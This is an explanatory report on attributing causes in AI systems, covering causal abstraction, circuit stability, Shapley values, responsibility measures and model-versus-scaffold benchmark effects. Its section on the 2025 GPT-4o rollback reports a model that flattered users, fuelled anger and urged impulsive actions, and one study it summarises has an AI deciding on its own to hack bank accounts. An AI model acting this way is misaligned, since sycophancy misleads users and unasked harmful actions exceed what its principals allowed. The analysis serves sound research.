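In a large model, a variable such as "more than 30 days have passed" is unlikely to have neurons of its own. Distributed alignment search therefore learns an alignment map, which re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between the source and base runs, then converts the result back into ordinary activations. Training adjusts the map until the model's answers after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers usually require the map to be linear, so that a variable corresponds to a direction or a flat subspace, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

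Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers interventions that copy values from runs on other inputs. It assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer retains enough information to identify the input, that for each output, every layer has an activation that can produce it, and that the network has enough neurons in a suitable order.

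Intuitively, if the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can recover the base and source inputs, compute the algorithm's answer, and select activations that make the network give that answer. The network then passes the test because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

The researchers also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the indirect object identification task. Their algorithm for this name-completion task has a single variable that records the order in which the two names appear. Flexible maps reached near-perfect IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had already aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly at step 0. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

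In a small perceptron that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps found the variables of two algorithms less easily in the third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear maps found them equally well in every layer, and reached over 80% IIA before the perceptron was trained. IIA for a third algorithm stayed at around 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still being too small. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but training will not always find it.

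A high IIA therefore means little without an assumption about how models encode information. Linearity is a reasonable assumption for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify favouring linearity, and even their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's task accuracy.

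### Linear maps can pass too

Restricting the maps removes the most extreme results but does not guarantee that the variable is real. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add one neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman, and connect it to nothing. A linear map can still make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

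Suppose the extra neuron has activation g = −1 for a man and g = +1 for a woman. Let n be the activation along the direction that sets the verb, where a positive value gives "are" and a negative one gives "is". Both sentences have singular subjects, so n = −0.4 in each. Now rotate these two coordinates by 45 degrees:

u = (g + n)/√2
v = (g − n)/√2

Copying u from the woman's sentence into the man's gives u = 0.6/√2 and leaves v = −0.6/√2. Then n = (u − v)/√2 = 0.6, and the model predicts "are". Changing g alone would have no effect, because no later neuron takes it as input. The swap makes gender appear to determine the verb because u combines g, which differs between the sentences, with n, an unrelated direction that affects the output.

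Trained models contain such pairs of directions even when no one has added a neuron. The researchers produced the false link between gender and verb number in Pythia-1B, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They then tested two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where an interpretability benchmark had proposed the carried one as a plausible internal variable. Setting the carry to zero in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts with rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the researchers found a variable that worked when they used the slightly more flexible map.

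It was very probably not the variable that the model uses to add. In the two dimensions the map selected, problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. Ablating both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after ablating random pairs of dimensions. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that later layers might have compensated for the loss, as McGrath and colleagues found in other models. To check the method, Sutter and colleagues also mapped genuine subject-verb agreement, and there each sentence already lay in the region that produced its own verb form. Llama may still have a real carry variable somewhere else.

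### More tests, and new ones

Another reply is to require explanations to pass several independent tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found emotional responses in a dead fish, recommends repeating each analysis on a network with randomised weights. This control would have exposed the flexible maps on Pythia, which scored almost perfectly even before the model was trained. It helps less with the XOR networks, because they do compute XOR and the open question is how.

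The paper also gives a condition for an explanation to be unique. The researcher chooses a distribution μ over questions about the network, such as what it would answer after a particular intervention. She also chooses a set E of admissible explanations and a measure D of error. An explanation e then has the expected error

L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e)

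The explanation is identifiable if only one member of E has the lowest expected error, ignoring differences the researcher declared irrelevant in advance. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) equals 1 − L(e), where L(e) is the expected error, when the questions are equally likely interchange interventions and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. If some explanations have no error, asking more questions can only shrink that group, and allowing more kinds of explanation can only enlarge it. Allowing non-linear maps enlarges it so much that a high score is uninformative.

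This suggests preferring the explanation that best predicts the effects of new interventions, but a lot depends on what is new about them. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the IIA was low because the map had memorised its training data. Testing on new inputs did not expose the parasite features, however, since they also worked on sentences and sums held out from training.

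The score for the XOR networks already covers every pair of inputs, so there are none left to hold back for testing. A researcher would need a different kind of intervention, such as forcing the two first-layer neurons into the combination that no input produces. This would distinguish "at least one of these is true" from "a copy of the first". It is debatable whether that difference matters, since it doesn't affect what the network does in normal use.

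Preferring the simplest explanation does not always identify a single one either. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not narrow the candidates to one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a model whose two simplest explanations are mirror images of each other, so simplicity cannot be used to choose between them.

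### Circuits that change with the data

A researcher who would accept any circuit that works may still get a different one each time she searches. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts and repeated the whole circuit search on each. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. For example, two circuits with 100 connections each that share 60 score 60/140, or about 0.43.

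The circuits found in GPT-2 Small and two Llama models of about 1 billion parameters changed substantially with the sample of prompts, their wording and the search settings. Gradient-based approximations caused some of this variation, but the exact effect of a connection in GPT-2 Small also varied a great deal from prompt to prompt. A circuit built from average effects may therefore describe few individual prompts well, just as the average effect of the retailer's new prompt could not explain a particular refund.

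*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested a method called CEAP on samples of 1,000 prompts. CEAP produced more consistent circuits than the standard gradient method, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. The paper also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so some of the apparent instability could be real variation in how the model handles different prompts. If so, researchers should report that variation instead of averaging it out.

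For image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit will stay stable under a limited number of changes to the dataset. Repeated runs with different random seeds had an average overlap of 0.973 across 100 image classes. *CIRCUS* (2026) instead repeats the search under many analyst settings and records how often each connection appears, which separates a stable core from connections that depend on the settings. Its tests cover only models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on short factual prompts.

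Greater stability is useful, but it does not make an explanation unique. A program that always returned the first of the 85 perfect XOR circuits would score the maximum 1.0 for overlap, even though the other 84 would fit just as well.

### Accepting more than one explanation

Some researchers would accept several explanations and choose among them according to purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make identical predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests checking whether different methods find equivalent features, which a researcher can do without believing in one true explanation.

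Any of the explanations will do if they agree on what the user needs to know. Suppose two of them fit the refunds agent's model equally well, but one places the deadline check in layer 12 and the other in layer 20. Either could be used to predict which tickets will go wrong. An engineer who wants to repair the model wouldn't know which layer to edit, though she could try both edits and measure the results. The evidence wouldn't justify naming layer 12 as the cause in an incident report.

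*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one. Such a report can still support a definite attribution. In the second XOR network, the four matching formulas have 12 placements in total. All 12 put the test for "both inputs" (or its negation) on the same first-layer neuron, and they differ only on the other neurons. That attribution is therefore correct if the true explanation is among the 12. Further interventions might also narrow the list. They could not do so if the candidates were a system property and the component properties that determine it.

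## Dividing an effect among parts that act jointly

Suppose the retailer's engineers have settled every factual question about the wrongful refund. They know what each component did and can rerun the ticket with any combination of faults repaired. They may still disagree about how much of the $180 to attribute to each fault, because there are several reasonable ways to divide an effect that two faults produced together.

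The two faults are the prompt line about settling matters at first contact and the wrong delivery date from the database. If the refund happens only when both are present, they combine like a logical AND. Repairing either one prevents the refund, so each has an effect of 1 and seems fully responsible, and the effects add up to 2 although the retailer paid only one refund. If either fault is enough to cause the refund, they combine like a logical OR. The refund then still happens when only one is repaired, so each has an effect of 0 and the refund seems to have no cause.

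The engineers could also start with a fault-free system and introduce one fault at a time. Each fault then has an effect of 0 under AND and 1 under OR, the reverse of the earlier results. The two directions of activation patching differ in the same way, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that neither direction alone recovers every connection into both AND and OR gates. Running both tests gives the engineers two numbers per fault instead of one.

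### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a cost among the players who incurred it together. Let N be the set of n parts, and let v(S) be the outcome when only the parts in S are present. The share of part i is

φᵢ = sum over all S not containing i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of parts in S. An equivalent procedure, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also describe, is to add the parts one at a time in random order. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome when it arrives.

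Two faults can be added in only two orders. If the failure requires both faults (AND), the first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each fault comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. If either fault alone is enough (OR), the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each again gets 0.5. Likewise, if wrongful refunds rise from 5% to 60% only when both faults are present, each fault gets 27.5 percentage points, and each would get the same if either fault alone raised the rate to 60%.

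The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) sets out:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole difference between having all the parts and having none.
- Symmetry: interchangeable parts get equal shares.
- Linearity: if an outcome is a weighted sum of two others, so are the shares.
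- Null player: a part that never changes the outcome gets nothing.

If two faults are interchangeable, any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry must assign half the effect to each, regardless of what happens when only one is present. The split therefore can't show whether the effect requires both faults (AND) or either one is enough (OR).

Semivalues drop the efficiency axiom but keep the other three. They weight a part's contributions according to how many parts are already present. With two faults, let w be the weight on a fault's contribution when the other fault is already present, and 1 − w the weight when it is absent. Each fault then gets w under AND and 1 − w under OR. Setting w = 1 gives the repair test, and w = 0 gives the test that introduces one fault at a time. The Shapley value has w = 0.5, the only weight that gives each fault the same share under AND and OR.

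That may not matter if the retailer wants to charge the cost of wrongful refunds to two teams' budgets, since the charges have to add up to the total. It matters a lot to an engineer deciding what to repair, because she can repair whichever fault is cheaper under AND but has to repair both under OR.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation is a test of whether a particular event caused a particular outcome, and does not divide the outcome among its causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of the definition. All three require that the cause and the outcome both happened, that the cause contains nothing superfluous, and that the outcome depends on the cause under some permitted contingency, meaning a setting of the other variables.

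Under AND, correcting either fault alone would have prevented the refund, so every version counts both as causes. The versions differ on OR. The original version lets the engineer suppose that the date had been correct, in which case removing the prompt line would have prevented the refund. The prompt line is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the wrong date. Halpern's modified version, also used for the router's note and the wrong date, lets her hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. The two faults together are then the cause, and each is strictly only part of it.

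*What caused what?* (2017) proposes a rival account with the opposite labels. The pair of faults is the cause under AND, but under OR the cause is one fault or the other, and nothing determines which. The paper says that Halpern's modified version arguably gets the two cases backwards. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one. The sentence "the two faults jointly caused the refund" in an incident report could therefore mean that both were needed or that either was enough, depending on the author's definition.

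Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original definition into a number. A cause has a degree of responsibility of

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that someone would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. Under AND, k = 0 and each fault gets 1. Under OR, the engineer must first repair the other fault, so k = 1 and each gets 1/2.

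If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6, because five other voters would have to switch before that voter's own vote became decisive. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. The corresponding Shapley values, with a vote for the other candidate as the baseline, are 1/11 and 1/6. Both methods give each winning voter more in the closer election, but only the Shapley values add up to 1 in each election, so only they can be read as shares of the victory.

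Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. Suppose three agents object to a payment, and any one objection is enough to block it. Each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the payment stays blocked even if two objections fail. They also define a degree of blame, which averages responsibility over the situations that an agent considered possible before acting. In a firing squad of ten where one unknown rifle is loaded, the marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10.

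### Reporting the interaction separately

A third option is to stop dividing the joint part of the effect and report it separately. For the prompt line P and the wrong date D, the interaction is

I = v(P, D) − v(P) − v(D) + v(∅)

This equals 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 under AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under OR, and 0 if the effects are additive. In the example with rates, it is 60 − 5 − 5 + 5 = 55 percentage points, the amount that there was no obvious way to divide.

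The formula also shows why AND and OR give the same Shapley values. With two parts, a part's Shapley value is its effect on its own plus half the interaction, which is 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 under AND and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 under OR. Reporting the two terms separately distinguishes the cases. Inside a model, one would expect a negative interaction between a layer and a later layer that compensates when the first is removed. A positive interaction resembles synergy, though synergy concerns what someone can learn about an outcome by observing the parts together.

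With more than two parts, the Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over the possible groups S of other parts:

Iᵢⱼ = sum over all S containing neither i nor j of [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

If a failure needs three faults at once, any two of them have an interaction of 0 without the third and 1 with it, so the index is 1/2 for every pair. You can't tell from the pairwise values alone that all three faults are necessary. Ten parts have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations, so exact calculation soon takes a lot of computation, especially when each combination requires rerunning an agent, as it does for Shapley estimates over agent steps.

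The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose each of two changes alone raises a failure rate from 5% to 10%, and both together raise it to 20%. In percentage points, the interaction is 20 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 5. But each change doubles the rate whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is zero on a logarithmic scale.

### What counts as absent

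All these numbers depend on what it means for a part to be absent. In the example with rates, the engineers compared the wrong date with a correct one, and each fault got 27.5 points. Suppose instead that they compare it with no date, and that without a date the agent pays 5% of refunds wrongly under the old prompt and 60% under the new line. The prompt line then gets all 55 points and the wrong date gets none, although the system that failed is the same.

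Sundararajan and Najmi show that this problem undermines the claim that Shapley values are unique. The axioms fix the shares once v is given, but researchers define v in different ways. Some replace absent inputs with baseline values. Others average the model's output over recorded cases that match the inputs that are present, which brings back the difference between observing an input's value and setting it.

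Averaging over matching records can give the policy handbook a non-zero share even though it had no effect on refunds. Take a disputed ticket where the agent consulted the handbook, and let v be the rate of wrongful refunds among matching records. Then v(∅) = 0.26, v(handbook) = 0.65, v(dispute) = 0.90 and v(both) = 0.90. The handbook adds 0.39 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is about 0.20 out of a total of 0.64. If v is instead the rate when someone sets the variables, the handbook's share is 0. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model that predicted diabetes progression from three of ten available features. Averaging over matching records gave the seven unused features non-zero shares, while the baseline method gave them zero.

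### How many parts, and which combinations

The shares also depend on how the engineers divide the system into parts. Suppose the prompt line and the wrong date are both necessary, and someone splits the date fault in two. The wrong date might have occurred only because the agent's query omitted the order number and the database defaulted to the latest delivery. Or two separate records might have contained the wrong date, either of which was enough.

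| How the engineers describe the date fault | Shapley value of the prompt line | Shapley value of each date fault | Degree of responsibility of the prompt line |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fault | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two faults, both needed | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Two faults, either enough | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 |

In the last row, the prompt line completes the failure in every order except the two in which it comes first, so its share is 4/6. The prompt's share ranges from a third to two thirds even though the prompt itself stays the same. A team could reduce its share of the blame by splitting another team's component into several necessary steps.

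The degree of responsibility is steadier in this example, but it changes in others. It falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if three faults are each sufficient instead of two. Chockler and Halpern also discuss Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first. In a model that records only the throws, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, her degree rises to 1, because we can hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit. But this means imagining that Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's perfectly accurate throw still misses. If we rule out that combination as unreasonable, her degree falls back to 1/2.

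Halpern found that adding variables can also change which events count as causes. Suppose either fault is enough for the refund, and the engineers add variables that record whether the prompt line acted alone, the date acted alone or both acted together. Each fault then becomes a full cause under the modified definition. If they add only a variable for the date acting alone, the prompt line is a cause and the date is not part of one. Halpern considers this a strength, because the choice of variables reflects what the investigator cares about. That seems right, but the investigator should then defend the choice of variables as well as the calculation.

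The Shapley formula needs a value for every combination of parts, even those that cannot occur. For example, the bug in Claude Code's caching change could not have existed without the change. If an analyst assigns the bug without the change an outcome of 0, the bug and the change each get half the harm. If she counts only the order in which the change comes first, the bug gets all of it, which fits the intuition that the change would have been harmless if written correctly. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) defends departing from symmetry in this way, arguing that the four axioms are often too restrictive and leave out causal knowledge.

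### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

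OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to a single cause, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in a post on its developer forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described a joint cause, an update that combined several changes, including to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but may have helped to tip the model into sycophancy in combination. One change added a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

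Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1, each of three new signals has a weight of 0.3, and the model becomes sycophantic once the primary signal makes up less than 60% of the total. The primary signal makes up 77% of the total with one new signal, 62.5% with two, and 53% with three. The new signals therefore pass when tested individually or in pairs, but fail when all three are tested together. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the sycophancy.

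The public evidence doesn't establish that the real changes interacted like this. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so a change could look beneficial in testing while making the model slightly more sycophantic. Three small increases that added up without interacting, or a large effect from the ratings signal alone, would fit OpenAI's account equally well. OpenAI could distinguish these possibilities by training models with all eight combinations of the three named changes and measuring sycophancy in each, but its account contains no such comparison. The emergency change to the system prompt doesn't identify the cause either, since a new instruction can reduce a problem that came from training.

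Testing a combination of changes reveals a problem only if one of the tests measures it. OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and the offline evaluations generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

### How people divide causality

The formal measures may also describe how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which members of a group counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual test or a model based on how far each member's count was from the truth.

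Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how describing an AI system as several components affects people's judgements of causality. Participants read about a user who asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack bank accounts. They then rated each party's causal role from 0 to 100. Participants who read about a single AI gave the user an average of 50.9 and the AI 79.5. Those who read that a language model planned the hack and an "agentic tool" carried it out gave the user an average of 25.0, the language model 68.7 and the tool 78.4. When the user had explicitly ordered the hack, splitting the AI into components made little difference.

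Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the components, which leaves less for the user. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The two versions were tested in separate studies with separately recruited samples, and only the one-unit version mentioned that the user wanted the money for a political campaign. An earlier study in the same series used a one-unit story without the campaign, and the user averaged 42.2. Measured from that figure, the fall is about 17 points instead of 26. Carro and Lagnado also report that splitting the AI lowered its rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone, and the average of the two components is about 73.5.

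Chockler and Halpern's measure would not predict a fall in the user's rating. The hack needed the request, the plan and the execution, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 however many components the AI contains. Participants who read the split version seem to have seen the request as more necessary, even though they rated the user as less of a cause. They put the chance of the hack without the user's contribution at 31 out of 100, compared with 41 in the one-unit version.

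## Separating the model from its scaffold and environment

A company choosing an AI system often wants to know how much of its performance comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. A model cannot carry out a task without some scaffold, so researchers cannot measure the model's contribution in isolation and can only compare whole systems that differ in one part. Some also vary the environment, the situation in which the system acts, to find out what makes unwanted behaviour more likely.

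### Every model under every scaffold

A crossed design runs every model under every scaffold on the same tasks. Suppose the retailer tests an old and a new model, each with an old and a new scaffold, on the same test tickets. The table gives the share of tickets each of the four combinations handles correctly.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 50% |
| New model | 50% | 80% |

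The model's main effect is its average effect across the scaffolds. The new model adds 10 points with the old scaffold and 30 with the new one, so the model's main effect is 20 points. The scaffold's main effect is also 20 points. The interaction, calculated as it was for the prompt line and the wrong date, is 80 − 50 − 50 + 40 = 20 points.

Upgrading both the model and the scaffold raises the success rate from 40% to 80%. The new model adds 10 percentage points with the old scaffold and 30 with the new one. The model's Shapley value is 20 points, the average of the two. So when we say how much of the improvement is due to the model, we need to state which scaffold we are assuming.

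With more models and scaffolds, researchers usually report shares of the variance. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the average score of model m under scaffold h in repetition s as

score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕₛ

where μ is the overall average, α the model effect, β the scaffold effect, γ the interaction and ε the variation between repeated runs. If every combination has the same number of runs, the squared terms add up exactly to the total variation. In the retailer's table μ is 55, α and β are each plus or minus 10, and γ is plus or minus 5. The model and the scaffold then account for 44% of the variance each and the interaction for 11%. That 11% looks minor, but it is enough to triple the model's effect from one scaffold to the other.

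The shares also depend on what the researcher chose to compare. If the retailer had tested the old model against a near copy of itself, the model's share would have been close to zero.

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models under five scaffolds, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 107 medical tasks, repeating each combination three times for a total of 8,025 runs. The scaffold and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance in outcomes, and no scaffold was best for every model and kind of task. On questions about long patient histories, Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B scored 0.49 under the ZeroClaw scaffold and 0.77 under Codex. The scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how well they did on the questions they all answered.

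A scaffold has several components, so the same researchers built one with switches for context management, planning and the way it presents tools. Hiding the tools behind a search function, which is meant to save context, sometimes used more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or lowered accuracy.

*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components with an 8-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. Adding up the components' separate effects predicted left-out combinations well, with an R² of 0.872. Including interactions between pairs lowered this to 0.748. The paper concludes that developers can assess each component independently. That may be true of this model and benchmark, but the version with interactions estimated 16 numbers from only 32 averages, so it could easily have missed a real interaction.

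### What a leaderboard can separate

Controlled experiments are expensive, and much of the available data comes from leaderboards. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) reports the accuracy and cost of models on agent benchmarks, usually with both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) used HAL results for 18 models to ask whether models or scaffolds explain more of the differences in performance.

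They converted each accuracy p to a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. A rise from 94% to 95% then counts nearly five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. They then predicted the logit from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost with a regression. Its adjusted R², the share of variance explained with a penalty for extra variables, was 0.519. Adding a separate term for each scaffold, on its own, raised the adjusted R² more than adding one for each model did. A similar regression that included both groups of terms gave much the same result whichever group was entered first.

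In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the general scaffold's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

There are several reasons to doubt that scaffolds generally matter more than models. Most of the scaffolds in the data appear on only one benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues put the benchmarks into the regression first, so that high scores on an easy benchmark would not be attributed to the scaffold. But the comparison still favours scaffolds. The regression gives each model one term for all its benchmarks, so if a model codes well and browses badly, the difference is treated as noise. A specialist scaffold's term only has to fit the one benchmark it was designed for.

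Better models tend to cost more, so controlling for cost may have removed part of their measured advantage. The result is about performance at a given price, and a company that cares only about accuracy might reach a different conclusion.

The regression also treats the effects of models, scaffolds and benchmarks as additive, although the same data contain large interactions. On GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that require searching the web and reading files, a specialist scaffold improved the performance of some models and worsened that of others. Only about 58% of model pairs kept the same order under both scaffolds, compared with the 50% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. On CORE-Bench Hard, the rankings under CORE-Agent and Claude Code were negatively correlated.

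Finally, a developer may train a model for a particular scaffold. Claude models did exceptionally well under Claude Code, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude, but they say their data cannot show whether this happened. If it did, some of what looks like the model's ability or the scaffold's quality comes from training the model's weights to work with that scaffold.

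In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger set of HAL results and 13 other benchmarks. In their HAL data, the leaderboard is far from a fully crossed design. Six of its nine benchmarks have two scaffolds and the other three have three. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, only one of the 13 models ran under both scaffolds.

Instead of asking which part explains more variance, Hardy and colleagues asked whether a ranking would hold up with different tasks and scaffolds. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, they define

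reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/nₜ + V(model × scaffold)/nₛ + V(rest)/(nₜnₛ)]

where each V is a variance, nₜ is the number of tasks and nₛ the number of scaffolds. The scaffold's main effect is absent because a scaffold that helps every model equally does not change their order. If V(model) and V(model × scaffold) are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67, however many tasks the researcher adds. Ten scaffolds would raise the ceiling to 0.91.

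Across benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models and from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold. An unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. The leaderboard is therefore a good guide for someone who wants to deploy one of the listed systems unchanged, because the fit between model and scaffold is part of what they would be deploying, but it is much weaker evidence that one model is better than another.

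### A controlled comparison on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used a preregistered crossed design in which five models attempted 139 GAIA questions three times under each of three scaffolds. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater (PAR) gives the same model three roles, one of which reviews the answers. The third scaffold has the model write a complete plan before it can use any tools. Counting technical failures as wrong answers, the success rates on the 86 harder questions were as follows:

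| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

GPT-5.5 scores higher than Gemini under ReAct and lower when the model plans first, although differences this small on 86 questions could be chance. Across all five models, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect every model equally (p < 0.0001). Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but on the harder questions Opus gained at least as much from the structured scaffolds as the weaker Claude models did.

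The study's headline figure for Opus is a 28-point gap between PAR and ReAct, twice the gap in the table. An error involving Anthropic's API ended 43 of Opus's 258 attempts under PAR and 53 under the planning scaffold, but none under ReAct. Excluding those attempts raises Opus's success rate under PAR to 84% and leaves it at 56% under ReAct. But the error tended to occur when the software had removed earlier web addresses from the model's context, which may have happened more often in long attempts at hard questions. If so, excluding the failed attempts inflates PAR's success rate, and the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

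ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser in place of a search function, so comparisons with ReAct mix the effects of the loop and the tools. PAR and the planning scaffold had the same tools, so the 20-point difference between them for Haiku is better evidence that the loop itself matters. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so the effects may differ in ordinary use.

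Small crossed designs can be very noisy. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models under four scaffolds on 15 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 27 points, but that is only four of the 15 tasks, and noise between single trials was about 13 points in one combination of model and scaffold. The paper therefore presents its figures as estimates, not as a hypothesis test.

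### One model, two scores

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% under its Standard harness and 99.9% under its Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations.

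The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, "max" for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. At the "high" setting, the scores were 54.8% under Standard and 99.9% under the adapter. Moving from low to maximum reasoning effort raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7% under Standard but only from 98.0% to 98.6% under the adapter. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, since a score of 98.0% has little room to rise. Even on the logit scale, the effect of reasoning effort is nearly six times larger under Standard.

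OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a likely mechanism in July. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every move, so Sol had to work out each game again from the beginning. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has a commercial interest in these settings, which it recommends to its customers, but the effect is in the same direction as in ARC Prize's later results for Astra.

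OpenAI also says that it trains and deploys its models with these settings. One could therefore say that the adapter adds 37 points to Astra's score, or that the Standard harness removes 37 points by taking away memory that Astra learned to rely on. Both describe the same difference, measured from different baselines. ARC Prize now reports both scores because it regards Standard as the fair way to compare developers and the adapter as a test of a model with the features its developer designed for it.

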